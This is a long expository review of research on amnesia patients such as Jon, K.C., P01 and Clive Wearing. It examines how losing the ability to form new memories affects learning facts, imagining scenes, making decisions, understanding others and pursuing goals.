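Children with amnesia can still acquire language and factual knowledge, although adults with the same brain damage learn very few new facts. *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people, Beth, Jon and Kate. One had suffered a brain injury at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. Their hippocampi were between 43 and 61 per cent of the normal size. Their parents completed a questionnaire listing 29 kinds of everyday memory lapse, and reported that most happened more than once a week, and often every day. All three nevertheless attended mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and knowledge of facts were in the low average to average range.

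Jon, Kate and Beth differed in how well they learned new combinations. In one test, they heard 20 voices, each paired with a face, and then had to choose the right face for each voice. Healthy people needed 1.8 rounds on average to get at least 18 right. Jon needed five, as many as the slowest healthy person. Kate needed six, and Beth had not succeeded after ten. In another test, they had to learn where each of 20 objects belonged on a screen, and after ten rounds all three were barely above chance. Beth had also struggled more intellectually than the others, but scans showed that she had lost white matter outside the hippocampus, which may have been the cause.

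Later patients show the same pattern. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports on 18 patients with an average IQ of 95 and an average memory quotient of 61. They did about as well as healthy people on reading and number skills, and very well on tests of vocabulary and of how the things in pictures relate to each other. Most had been injured around birth, and they had learned to walk and talk at the usual ages. Their families noticed a problem only later, when the children kept losing belongings, forgot birthday parties and holidays, and could not remember what a lesson had been about.

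Jon often visits the researchers' laboratory in London by underground train. On one visit the station lift was broken, and he had to climb 171 steps to the street. When he arrived, he told the researchers that he had taken the lift. They asked how he knew, and he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had learned the usual routine of the journey but could not remember the climb he had just made. On a test of general knowledge, Jon did slightly better than a group of eight university students. Kumaran and colleagues note that his memory still makes it difficult for him to work, though he has a job as a gardener's assistant.

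K.A., the Frenchman injured at birth, has an even larger gap between his knowledge of facts and his memory for events. His developmental amnesia is among the most severe known, but Jonin and colleagues found that he did better than 75 per cent of people on the general information part of the intelligence test. *Superior explicit memory despite severe developmental amnesia* describes his knowledge of facts as superior to that of comparable healthy people.

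These patients learn facts slowly. In one experiment, Jon and two other men with developmental amnesia read and heard short texts six times and answered questions after each reading. Their recall reached about 35 per cent of the information by the third reading and then stopped improving. But they forgot none of it over the following week, and when they could choose the answer from a list, they scored above 80 per cent, about as well as healthy people.

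The researchers therefore let patients practise by choosing answers from a list. Four patients watched videos based on the same texts and took a multiple-choice test after each viewing. They could later answer 85 per cent of the questions without seeing the options. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the videos and how much from the new kind of practice. When asked to say what they remembered from the videos, the patients still struggled, and some became upset.

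Another experiment suggests how slow learners can end up with normal knowledge. Jon and a group of healthy people learned new facts in two sessions within a 12-week period. The healthy people needed three rounds to learn the facts reliably. Jon had learned only half of them after six rounds, and he sometimes forgot facts he had got right the round before. At the end of the 12 weeks, he remembered 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and 33 per cent of those from the second. The healthy people remembered 20 and 41 per cent, which was not significantly more. The gap had narrowed because they had forgotten most of what they had learned so quickly. A child who hears the same words and facts for years might therefore be held back less by slow learning than a single laboratory session suggests.

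### How do they learn facts?

Vargha-Khadem and colleagues concluded that only episodic memory depends fully on the hippocampus. On their account, the cortex next to it can learn facts by itself. Someone who encounters a fact many times in different settings gradually learns what those occasions have in common, without remembering any one of them. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) thought this made good sense. It would explain why repetition helps so much, and how Jon can know that he always takes the lift without remembering taking it.

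The case of Valentine, a girl injured at birth, also supports this account. She remembered fewer events from her own life than other people her age, but she recalled facts about it, such as her teachers' names, as well as they did, and she recalled facts from the most recent period better. If facts had to depend on the hippocampus for years before the cortex could store them, her memory for recent facts should have been the weakest.

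If the cortex can learn facts alone, however, adults with damage only to the hippocampus should also be able to learn them. P.S. was a woman whose brain was starved of oxygen when she was 40. Her scans, like Jon's, showed damage only to the hippocampus. She still had nearly normal knowledge of words she had learned before the injury, but she was worse than healthy people at recognising words that had come into use and people who had become famous since then.

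Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that age explains the difference because a young brain can reorganise to learn facts without much help from the hippocampus, while an adult's brain keeps relying on the damaged structure. If so, reorganisation preserves only some kinds of memory, since children injured at birth still become amnesic for events. This explanation was largely untested when they proposed it, because no one had compared adults and developmental patients on the same tasks while accounting for how much damage each had. The two groups also have different opportunities to learn. Children spend years at school, whereas H.M.'s amnesia probably kept him from having many conversations about public figures, as O'Kane and colleagues point out.

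Another possibility is that what remains of the hippocampus still works. In brain scans, Jon's hippocampus was more active for the few events he could truly remember than for those he merely knew had happened. Some of it therefore seems to function, and it might also help him learn facts. But the same scans suggest that he needs it less for retrieving facts than for remembering events. K.A.'s hippocampus has shrunk so much that few of its nerve cells may be left. His fornix, the main bundle of fibres leading out of the hippocampus, has also shrunk badly, and the mammillary bodies it leads to were not visible on scans. Any working remnant would have few of its usual connections, so it is unlikely to explain his excellent general knowledge.

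Duff and colleagues doubt that any patient with amnesia has shown normal learning of facts. They argue that researchers first asked whether learning facts and remembering events both depend on the hippocampus. After H.M. and E.P. learned nothing, researchers asked instead whether amnesic patients could learn any facts at all, and took every success as evidence that learning facts does not require the hippocampus. Duff and colleagues also consider the usual comparison unfair, because a vocabulary test draws on years of repetition, while a memory test measures what someone retains from a single session. When patients with developmental amnesia take the same kind of laboratory test as adult patients, they learn slowly too.

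Patients' knowledge might also be less rich than a vocabulary test suggests. One woman with developmental amnesia listed as many features as healthy people did for things such as a squid, but fewer of her features concerned the thing's surroundings, such as living in the ocean. Half the healthy people had been to university, though, which may have given them an advantage. Adults with amnesia may have a similar problem even with words they learned long before their injury. In one experiment, they named only about half as many features of common things, such as a shirt, as healthy people did. Standard tests would miss this because they only require people to name an object or make a simple match between a word and its meaning.

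People evidently need the hippocampus to learn facts quickly and to recall them without prompting. But Duff and colleagues' evidence does not show that someone without a normal hippocampus must know little. K.A. and Jon know at least as much about the world as most people, even if they learned it slowly.

### What this means for growing up intelligent

The developmental cases are strong evidence that a child can become intelligent without normal episodic memory. They do not show that a child could do so with no episodic memory at all, because Jon remembers a few events and learned, with effort, which voice went with which face.

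These children's cases also cannot show whether intelligence could develop in someone who retained nothing, because all of them retained a great deal, even if they learned it slowly. E.P., who could not remember any new events, comes closest to having no new long-term memory, but even he formed habits, and he had grown up with a normal memory.

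## Which kinds of thinking suffer when new memories cannot form?

H.M. did well on short problems that an examiner set him, but he had very little to say about his own future. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied, "whatever is beneficial". *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* quotes this answer and notes that nobody published a formal study of his ability to imagine events. Researchers have since tested other patients, and many have trouble imagining scenes, learning which choices bring rewards, or solving problems that have no single right answer.

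These failures are the main evidence against a clean separation of memory from intelligence, but they are hard to interpret. The damage might impair thinking itself, or the patients might think normally but lack the memory that the task requires. They might lose track of a long task before finishing it, or the task might be one that healthy people do by recalling past events.

### Imagining a new scene

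In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five amnesic men to describe scenes they had never experienced. Scans showed damage to the hippocampus on both sides and none in the neighbouring cortex. The men's verbal IQs averaged 103, and their language and executive abilities were normal. The researchers compared the patients with ten healthy men, two matched to each patient on age, education and IQ.

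For each scene, the examiner read out a cue, such as lying on a white beach in a tropical bay, and the man described what he pictured in as much detail as he could. The examiner told him to make something up instead of recalling a real event. Seven scenes were ordinary places, including a pub, a market and a museum. The other three were things that might happen to him, such as an event the following weekend. The examiner could ask whether he saw anything else but could not suggest anything he had not already mentioned.

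The researchers counted four kinds of detail: where things were, which people and objects were present, what things looked, sounded or felt like, and what anyone thought, felt or did. They combined these counts with each man's own ratings of the scene, his answers about whether it was coherent, and a scorer's opinion of its quality. On the resulting scale of 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients gave fewer details of every kind, and less than half as many about where things were.

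Their scenes were also fragmented. After each one, both groups chose which of twelve statements fitted it, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" and "it was a collection of separate images". On a coherence scale from −6 to +6, the healthy men averaged 3.7 and the patients 0.1. Yet the patients rated their scenes as vivid as the healthy men did, felt as present in them, and found the task no harder.

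The patients might have done badly because they forgot the scene while describing it, so Hassabis and colleagues kept a card stating the topic on the desk, and the examiner checked that each patient still remembered the instructions and the scene he had created. None of the patients asked for clarification or repeated himself, as someone who had forgotten a detail might. One patient did no better on some scenes when given photographs of suitable objects, a recorded sound and a smell to help him, so his trouble was probably not in thinking of things to put in the scene.

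These precautions make forgetting an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out overload. A patient might remember each thing he has mentioned and still be unable to keep track of where a dozen of them are in one mental picture. After only 4 seconds, Yee and colleagues' patients had trouble remembering where the objects in a scene were. The main scorer also knew who was a patient, which could have biased the scores. A second scorer who did not know gave similar scores, but checked only two people's descriptions.

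### Patients who imagine normally

One of the five patients, P01, scored near the top of the healthy range. He was a former industrial biochemist with almost no reliable memories of his own life. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) tested whether he was an exception. They gave the same task to Jon, the man with developmental amnesia, because he resembled P01. Both men had lost about half the volume of their hippocampus, had an IQ a little over 110, and still showed some hippocampal activity in brain scans.

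| Average score | Five patients injured as adults | Jon | Ten healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.5 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Where things were (0 to 7) | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| People and objects (0 to 7) | 4.9 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Sensory detail (0 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Thoughts, feelings and actions (0 to 7) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Coherence (−6 to +6) | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Jon scored close to the healthy average on everything except sensory detail. Another of the original five patients was similar to Jon in age and IQ but scored only 20.3 for overall richness and −1.3 for coherence, so intelligence alone does not explain Jon's success.

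Jon and P01 described doing the task very differently. P01 said that a scene came to him "in one shot" and that he could move around in it. Jon said he found it hard to picture things, had worked at it for years, and started with one element before filling in the rest. He may therefore have reached a normal score by an unusual method, which would make his case weaker evidence about how people normally imagine. P01's success is harder to explain this way.

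### What causes the failures?

Hassabis and colleagues think the hippocampus provides a spatial setting and binds the details of a scene into it. Maguire and colleagues call this process scene construction. People would need it both to relive past events and to imagine new ones, so the same damage would impair both abilities. Poor imagination would then be a fault in thinking rather than a result of forgetting. Maguire and colleagues suggest that P01 and Jon may have enough working hippocampal tissue left to build scenes.

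Hassabis and colleagues doubt that a shortage of memories explains their results. People might imagine the future by recombining details of their past experiences, which would leave a patient who recalls few events with little material. But the researchers had chosen ordinary scenes that people can build from general knowledge, and the healthy men rated their scenes as only slightly similar to real memories. P01 also produced rich scenes despite remembering almost nothing of his own life.

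Race (2012) cites evidence that patients with worse memory for events also imagine the future less well, but both accounts predict this. Race also points out that patients who imagined well mostly had developmental amnesia or were in studies that let them choose what to imagine. A patient who can choose may pick something familiar. P01, however, succeeded with the same assigned scenes that the other four failed to imagine.

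Some researchers have suggested instead that the hippocampus supports a sense of oneself over time, which people need both to revisit their past and to picture their future. This would fit K.C., a man with severe amnesia who could do neither. But *The Hippocampus* notes that patients also fail to imagine scenes that are not set in the future and have nothing to do with them.

*Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (Squire, 2010) reported that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine the future normally. One patient with much larger temporal lobe damage remembered the distant past well but the recent past very poorly, and could also imagine the future. Squire concluded that imagining the future does not depend on the hippocampus.

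Defenders of scene construction reply that if people have to build scenes to relive the past, then Squire's patients, who could still relive the distant past, must have been able to build scenes. This makes his results consistent with the theory, but it does not explain why hippocampal damage spared scene construction in his patients and not in most of those tested by Hassabis and colleagues.

The cause of the damage might explain the difference. Squire points out in *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* that seven of the patients who failed at scene construction in two studies had had limbic encephalitis, which can also affect areas outside the temporal lobes. P01 had a different illness. Perhaps those seven failed because of damage that their scans missed.

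It is hard to tell from the volume of a damaged hippocampus how much of it still works. The six patients in this later paper had lost between 33 and 49 per cent of its volume, much like P01 and Jon, so they too might have relied on a working remnant. But two earlier patients with similar shrinkage turned out after death to have lost nearly all their hippocampal nerve cells.

Researchers disagree about how well H.C., who has developmental amnesia, can imagine the future. One group reported that H.C. had trouble doing so, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reported the reverse. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* lists H.M. among patients with severe impairments in imagining, although the evidence about him is only anecdotal.

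The damage that causes amnesia often harms imagination too, but P01 and the patient with large temporal lobe damage could both imagine new events in detail despite severe anterograde amnesia. These exceptions matter more to the claim about intelligence than the cause of the usual impairment does, because a person evidently does not need to form lasting new memories to imagine something new.

### Pictures simple enough to hold in mind

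Squire and his colleagues also tried to separate forming a mental picture from remembering it. Their six patients, whose damage appeared limited to the hippocampus, did four tasks that required only one or two simple images at a time. In one, they saw two objects for 3 seconds. A second after the objects vanished, an arrow appeared, and the patients judged whether it pointed to where one of the objects had been. In another, they decided whether an unfolded cube with arrows on it would match a finished cube. They also mentally rotated tilted letters and digits to tell whether the characters were backwards, and judged whether statements about the colour, shape or layout of things were true.

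The patients did as well as healthy people on all four tasks. For example, they judged 78 per cent of the statements correctly, compared with 76 per cent for healthy people. But they did worse on all the memory tests, which covered material from three of the tasks. On material from the arrow task, they scored 69 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for healthy people.

This is one of the few studies that separate thinking from remembering, because the same people succeeded at one and failed at the other with similar materials. It shows that patients with hippocampal damage can form and manipulate simple spatial images. Squire and colleagues accept that more elaborate scenes might still require the hippocampus. A beach with boats, people and palm trees is far more complex than two objects and an arrow, and may be more than working memory can hold, so these experiments cannot explain why the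 patients of Hassabis and colleagues failed.

### Learning from wins and losses

The Iowa Gambling Task tests whether people can learn from experience which of several options is best. Researchers designed it for people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These people had average intelligence and memory but made poor decisions in daily life.

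*It's All in How You Think About It* describes a task in which the player receives a loan of $2,000 and tries to make as much profit as possible by drawing 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some money, but some cards also carry a loss. The player has to find out from the cards how the decks differ.

Each card from decks A and B pays $100, while each card from C and D pays $50, so A and B can look better at first. But their losses are also larger. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, ten cards from A or B lead to an overall loss of $250, and ten from C or D to an overall gain of $250. To discover that A and B are worse, the player has to combine wins and losses from many cards, often with draws from other decks in between.

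Two earlier studies of amnesic patients had given conflicting results. In one, six patients did not learn to prefer the better decks, while in the other, a single patient learned normally. Only the six had to wait 10 seconds between cards, so that the researchers could measure their bodily reactions, and the wait might have given them time to forget.

*Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making* (Gupta and Duff, 2009) therefore tested five patients with profound amnesia, both with and without a 6-second wait between cards. Their memory scores averaged 63. Lack of oxygen had caused the amnesia in four patients and herpes encephalitis in the fifth. Healthy people of similar age, sex and education gradually came to prefer the better decks in both versions. The patients did not develop this preference in either version, whatever the extent of their damage,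 so the wait is unlikely to explain the earlier failures.

*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with hippocampal damage favoured no deck in particular, so they were not simply reckless. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage, by contrast, tend to prefer the decks with high wins and high risks. The hippocampal patients' skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotion, increased before they chose and after they saw the result. They were apparently reacting to the game without learning which decks were better. Craver and colleagues looked for impulsiveness or risk taking in K.C. and found no evidence of either.

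Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) argue in *Emotion-based learning* that people can learn the task through emotion alone, by developing a gut feeling about the decks, and that this kind of learning can survive profound amnesia. Turnbull also co-wrote the study of the single patient who learned normally. If that result is robust, a person can learn the task without normal declarative memory. But eleven patients in the two other studies failed to learn, so most people with amnesia apparently cannot rely on gut feeling to make up for what they forget.

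These experiments do not show whether the patients would choose well if they knew what the decks paid. Even with the wait between cards removed, the patients still had to learn from 100 cards. Bad choices by patients who had a written record of each deck's wins and losses would be better evidence of a fault in reasoning.

Amnesic patients also have trouble when the feedback is perfectly consistent. Kumaran and colleagues asked four of them to act as weather forecasters. On each trial, the patients saw two shapes, predicted sun or rain, and immediately learned whether they were right. Each of the eight patterns always meant the same weather. In four of them, only the position of a triangle mattered. In the other four, a square appeared with either a star or an ellipse, and only this pairing mattered. Someone who went by position alone, or only by the star or ellipse, could get all four patterns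 of one kind right but only half of the other four, or 75 per cent overall.

Even with up to 350 trials, the patients as a group learned less than healthy men about both positions and pairings. They did learn something, and what they could say about the rules afterwards matched the way they had played, so apparently they used what they had learned but had not learned enough.

Patt (2023) provides a more direct comparison. People with hippocampal damage chose between rewards that came after different delays, in one version hypothetically and in another while experiencing the outcomes as they went along. The patients chose normally in the hypothetical version. When they experienced the outcomes, they kept choosing the delayed reward even as the delay grew, and their choices changed less with longer delays than healthy people's did.

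The patients could evidently weigh a reward against a delay when someone described both to them, which suggests that they had no general difficulty with trade-offs. It is less clear what went wrong in the version where they experienced the delays themselves. They may have failed to remember earlier waits, or judged each wait differently while it was happening.

### Open-ended problems and creative thinking

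Many everyday problems, such as how to make friends in a new neighbourhood, have no single right answer. In 2011, Signy Sheldon and colleagues gave people problems like this, each with a happy ending, and asked them to fill in the steps between. Older adults and people with temporal lobe epilepsy suggested fewer useful steps than their comparison groups. The researchers linked this to poorer memory for past events, since people may work out what to do by recalling similar situations.

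These participants had less severe memory problems than H.M., so they probably did not lose track of a problem only a few sentences long. Their difficulty more likely came from having too little remembered material to draw on than from a task too long for working memory. But ageing and epilepsy can affect much of the brain besides the hippocampus, so the study is only indirect evidence about amnesia.

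Creative thinking may also depend on the hippocampus. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* argues that it must, because creativity requires people to combine existing ideas quickly in new ways. In 2013 Melissa Duff and colleagues tested this with the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, whose tasks include listing unusual uses for a common object and turning incomplete figures into drawings. Patients with hippocampal damage and severe amnesia scored lower than matched healthy people on both the verbal and the drawing tests.

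Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the drawing result, because an unfinished drawing stays on the page. But the tests reward having many different ideas, and people find ideas partly by searching their memories. Adults with amnesia list fewer features of common things than healthy people do, so they may also think of fewer uses for them. A low score could therefore mean that few ideas came to mind, even if the patient could have combined them well.

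Patients do better at counterfactual thinking, which is working out how an event might have gone differently. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, used two tasks that did not depend on remembering personal events. Patients with hippocampal damage did about as well as healthy people. They could take a complex event apart, add and recombine elements, change the order of events, and arrive at plausible alternatives. They differed mainly in that they tended to avoid alternatives that required them to picture a space. This is good evidence that people with amnesia can combine ideas in new ways, and it fits the view that the hippocampus helps people build scenes.

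People with amnesia therefore do best on short problems that have a definite answer and present all the relevant information. They have more trouble when they must gather the information themselves, whether by recalling details of past events or by combining feedback from many trials. Missing information can explain most of these failures without supposing that the patients reason badly. The fragmented scenes that some patients imagine are the best candidate for a fault in thinking itself, but P01's normal performance suggests that this fault comes from particular brain damage and not from being unable to form new memories.

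## Can a person without new memories pursue goals and make choices?

People with amnesia can often reason well about a problem that someone else sets them, but having and acting on their own goals may require more. In common use, "agency" can mean at least three things. One is acting for a reason, such as taking an umbrella because it is raining. Another is having stable values, such as preferring saving to spending whenever the choice comes up. A third is carrying a plan across interruptions, such as deciding on Monday to renew a passport and posting the form on Thursday after three busy days.

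A person could have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone might want the same thing every morning, for good reasons, but make no progress towards it because by the afternoon they have forgotten what they set out to do.

### The case of K.C.

Much of the evidence comes from Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known to researchers as K.C. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reviews his life and the studies he took part in. He had studied business administration and worked at a manufacturing plant, and he liked late nights and taking risks. In October 1981, when he was 30, a motorcycle accident left him unconscious for three days. After he came home six months later, it became clear that he could retain little new information.

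K.C. had also lost his memory of every event in his life, including events before the accident. He still knew many facts about himself. For example, he could name former co-workers in photographs, but he remembered nothing about working with them, even when he was in the picture. He could play chess and the piano. His IQ was average, at 99 in a 2003 assessment, while his general memory score was 61.

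After K.C. died in 2014, scans of his brain showed that the left hippocampus was 83 per cent smaller than in healthy people of his age, and the right 91 per cent smaller. He also had damage in the frontal lobes, the thalamus and elsewhere, so when he failed at a task, memory loss was only one possible cause. His successes are easier to interpret, because a task he could do normally is unlikely to depend on the tissue he had lost.

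In a conversation published in 1985, Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. was silent for 15 seconds, then said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "blank" and compared it to "swimming in the middle of a lake", with nothing to hold on to. Later tests confirmed that K.C., like many people with amnesia, could not imagine future events in his own life.

### Choosing between now and later

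Someone who cannot picture the future might not care about it. Researchers can test this by measuring delay discounting, which is how much less a person values a reward when they have to wait for it.

Suppose a person can have $100 in a year or a smaller amount today. The researcher first offers $50 today, and the person prefers to wait. The researcher raises the offer to $75, and the person takes it. The next offer is $62.50, and the steps keep halving until, after six choices, the researcher can estimate that the person would switch at about $70. For this person, a year's delay removes about 30 per cent of the reward's value. Repeating the procedure with other delays produces a curve of value against delay. Someone who cared only about the present would value any future reward at almost nothing, while someone indifferent to delay would value $100 in ten years at the full $100.

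In 2012 Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported that K.C.'s discounting curve looked like a healthy person's. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, then compared K.C. and five other people with amnesia with 20 healthy people. All six had trouble describing future events in any detail, but when they chose between immediate and delayed amounts of money, with delays from one week to ten years, their choices were within the normal range. K.C. was at the 50th percentile for patience when the delayed reward was $100 and at the 63rd when it was $2,000. The others ranged from about the 25th to the 80th percentile, with no clear tendency towards impatience or patience.

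K.C. said he went by a gut feeling. When Kwan asked what he would do with the money, he could not think of any way to spend it and said he supposed he would "put it in the bank". D.A., whose amnesia followed encephalitis, estimated inflation and interest rates, as he had learned to do in his former profession. None of the six reported imagining how they would spend the money, so they could apparently value it using general knowledge alone.

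The task involved 84 choices, with the delays in random order. K.C.'s choices formed an orderly pattern, though he is unlikely to have remembered his earlier answers well enough to match them. He probably weighed money against time in much the same way for each choice, as we would expect of someone with stable values.

K.C. was also normally sensitive to risk, and he made a common mistake in weighing it. He preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but he preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so a consistent person would choose the same amount both times. One theory is that people take the certain $3,000 because they foresee how much they would regret gambling it away. K.C. may have foreseen this regret too, but Gao and colleagues point out that if he could not, foreseen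 regret probably does not cause the mistake.

All the money in these experiments was hypothetical. Kwan cites studies in which healthy people chose similarly with real and hypothetical money, but people with amnesia may not. Patt's patients chose normally when someone described the delays to them, but not when they had to experience the delays themselves.

Amounts of money are also easy to compare without imagining anything. In *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013) instead offered people food, sport and cultural items. In some trials, people could see the immediate option but had to imagine the later one. People with Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus, were more impulsive specifically in these trials. This is only indirect evidence about amnesia, because Alzheimer's damages much more than the hippocampus.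 Still, K.C. might have been less patient if he had been choosing between a cake on the table and a concert next month.

Another of Kwan's experiments suggests that patience does not require a detailed picture of the future. Healthy people become more patient after a cue prompts them to imagine a particular event in their own future. Most of the people with amnesia also became more patient after these cues, although they could describe little of what they had imagined.

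### Understanding other people

People often need others' cooperation to get what they want, so they need some idea of what others think and feel. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. One view was that people work out what someone else feels by remembering how they felt in similar situations. If so, K.C., who had no such memories, should have been bad at it.

Rosenbaum, Stuss and colleagues (2007), in *Theory of Mind Is Independent of Episodic Memory*, tested K.C. and M.L., a man who had lost most of his memories of events after a cycling accident. In some tests, the men looked at photographs of people's eyes and judged whether the person was being playful or deceitful. In others, they listened to stories and worked out what the characters felt or believed. Both men did as well as 14 healthy people. Rosenbaum suggested that they relied on general knowledge about people.

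K.C. and M.L. had grown up with normal memories, and York University's *People with severe memory loss still sensitive to others* (2007) quotes Tulving's warning that episodic memory might be necessary for developing theory of mind. H.C., the woman with developmental amnesia whose ability to imagine the future is in dispute, provides some evidence that it is not. She suffered her brain injury in the first week of life, yet she performs normally on a wide range of standard theory-of-mind tests.

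However, the standard tests involve strangers or fictional characters. Rabin, Carson and colleagues (2013), in *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, showed H.C. photographs of strangers and of her relatives and friends at events she had not attended, and asked her to imagine what someone in each picture was thinking and feeling. She gave as many details that were not visible in the photographs as healthy women did when the people were strangers, but fewer than they did when she knew the people. Healthy people may draw on shared experiences when they think about someone close to them, and H.C. has few such memories. The standard tests may therefore overstate how well people with amnesia understand those they live with.

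### Are people with amnesia stuck in time?

*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) argues that the common description of people with amnesia as trapped in a permanent present confuses different abilities. Researchers first used "temporal consciousness" to mean the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones, but the term came to include knowing that one has a past and a future, and caring about them. K.C. could no longer relive or imagine events, but he had kept most of the other abilities.

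He knew, for instance, that nobody can change the past, and that people can change the future "by doing different things". He said that a future event will not always be in the future, because "time moves on". He also put 10 of 15 events from his life before the accident in the right order. Four of the five he misplaced were events he did not know about. But he tended to place events too close to the present, and he consistently underestimated his age by about ten years.

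Craver and colleagues also consider K.C.'s attitudes and choices, because he might have been able to talk about time even if it did not matter to him, much as people blind from birth can use visual metaphors. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest 1 per cent for living for present pleasure, and his highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for looking to the future. These results fit the patience he showed in choices about money.

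K.C.'s values may have been different before his accident. He had been a daredevil but was now calm and quiet, and he described his new personality accurately. Brain damage had apparently changed his character, but the new character remained stable even though he could not form new memories. He also responded consistently to moral dilemmas. He tended to favour helping the greater number, and each time he explained that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. The other patients did not favour this answer as strongly, so it probably reflects K.C.'s own character or his frontal damage more than his amnesia.

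The argument refutes the claim that people with severe amnesia have no sense of time, but it does not show that they can direct their own lives. In all these tests, someone else asked the question and K.C. answered immediately. He could explain what regret was but could not name any regrets of his own. Someone who says they look to the future may also do nothing about it. A plan succeeds only if the person acts on it later, and none of the tests required K.C. to do that. The choice between two sums of money, for example, was complete as soon as he made it.

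### Everyday life

K.C. was polite and friendly in daily life, but he rarely started a conversation. In *Memory as Social Glue* (2012), Davidson, Drouin and colleagues asked his mother and D.A.'s wife about the men's relationships, and compared the answers with those of 20 healthy men. Both patients had a normal number of close relationships, but about 80 per cent were with close family, compared with an average of 49 per cent for the healthy men. K.C. had made no new close friends in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made one in two decades. The healthy men had made, on average, about five in three decades and three in two decades, but some had made none, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

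The clearest difference was in social activities. Both patients had the lowest possible score for visiting neighbours, volunteering and going to religious or social groups, though they went on weekly outings with brain injury programmes. D.A.'s memory loss had also forced him to give up his career.

Forgetting may not have been what made K.C. so passive. D.A. also has severe amnesia, but he is still gregarious and jokes about his memory. K.C.'s frontal damage might explain the difference. Amnesia also doesn't always prevent people from forming relationships. When Davidson and colleagues studied H.C., she had seven close relationships and was engaged, and another densely amnesic woman had married after her injury.

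The case of JL, a 38-year-old man who lost his memory when his brain was starved of oxygen, shows more directly how amnesia can interfere with a goal. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* (Moore, Salas and colleagues, 2017) describes 72 weekly therapy sessions with him. He scored in the normal range on tests of planning and problem solving, but any distraction could make him lose track. In the first session, he mentioned his profession, an alarm went off in the room, and he soon mentioned it again as if for the first time.

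JL could act for good reasons. He has diabetes and needed his insulin about ten minutes before breakfast. When the nurses at his residential unit brought breakfast first, he refused to eat it because eating before his insulin would make his blood sugar fluctuate all day. He never referred to an earlier session, but his interests lasted, and he returned to the same topics week after week, especially sport.

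JL strongly wanted to live independently, but he mentioned this only now and then in the sessions, and he did not keep the discussion going or look for help. He may have forgotten the subject each time, but he also seemed untroubled by his memory loss, which could have made him less inclined to seek help. The staff did not let him go out alone, so there was little he could have done by himself. Even so, someone who loses track whenever a phone rings would find it hard to apply for housing, wait for a reply and prepare for an interview.

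### Plans that other people and devices carry

*Google Calendar*, a study of a man with severe memory problems, notes that there is little evidence that treatment can restore memory lost through brain injury. Rehabilitation therefore often tries to compensate for the loss instead. A diary can preserve an intention, but the person has to remember to look at it. A phone alarm goes off at the right time and shows the task, so the person only has to act before something distracts them. A caregiver can also notice when a plan no longer makes sense and change it.

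Even people with severe amnesia can learn fixed procedures with enough practice, so they may be able to learn to use a device. K.C. learned computer terms using letter cues that gradually disappeared, and Gao and colleagues credit this work with prompting rehabilitation efforts that continue today.

Most trials of phone reminders have involved people with other conditions. *Metamemory* describes a four-week trial in which 52 people with mild cognitive impairment used a reminder app or a voice recorder and forgot fewer of the things they meant to do. In another study of 22 people with Alzheimer's disease, those who used a phone calendar missed fewer tasks than those who used a paper one. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* still describes the evidence on memory technology in dementia as limited and cites a 2017 review that found no eligible studies. People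 with mild impairment may remember making a plan when a reminder prompts them, but K.C. probably would not have, so these results do not show how well such aids would have worked for him.

People also have to be willing to use the aid. The man studied in *Google Calendar* had turned down other methods because he thought they might stigmatise him. He agreed to use a phone, which most people carry anyway.

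Someone with severe amnesia also has to trust whoever writes their notes. People with normal memories usually know why they wrote a note and may notice if someone has changed it, but a person with severe amnesia may have only the note itself to go on. If a caregiver writes "stay in today", the person may follow someone else's plan without knowing who made it or whether the reason for it still applies.

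JL had learned to manage his diabetes long before his injury, so he could object when the nurses got his insulin wrong. He would find it much harder to challenge a mistake in a treatment that began after the injury. People who write their own reminders keep more control. H.C. organises her social life with a smartphone, though her amnesia is less severe than K.C.'s was.

### Clive Wearing's diary

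Even a person's own notes may not help if the person does not believe them. Clive Wearing, a British musician, developed one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record after herpes encephalitis. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) quotes entries from his diary. At 2:10 one afternoon he wrote that he was "properly awake", at 2:14 that he was "finally awake", and at 2:35 that he was "completely awake". In another entry, which he also later crossed out, he wrote that he had woken for the first time at 9:40 in the evening, "despite my previous claims".

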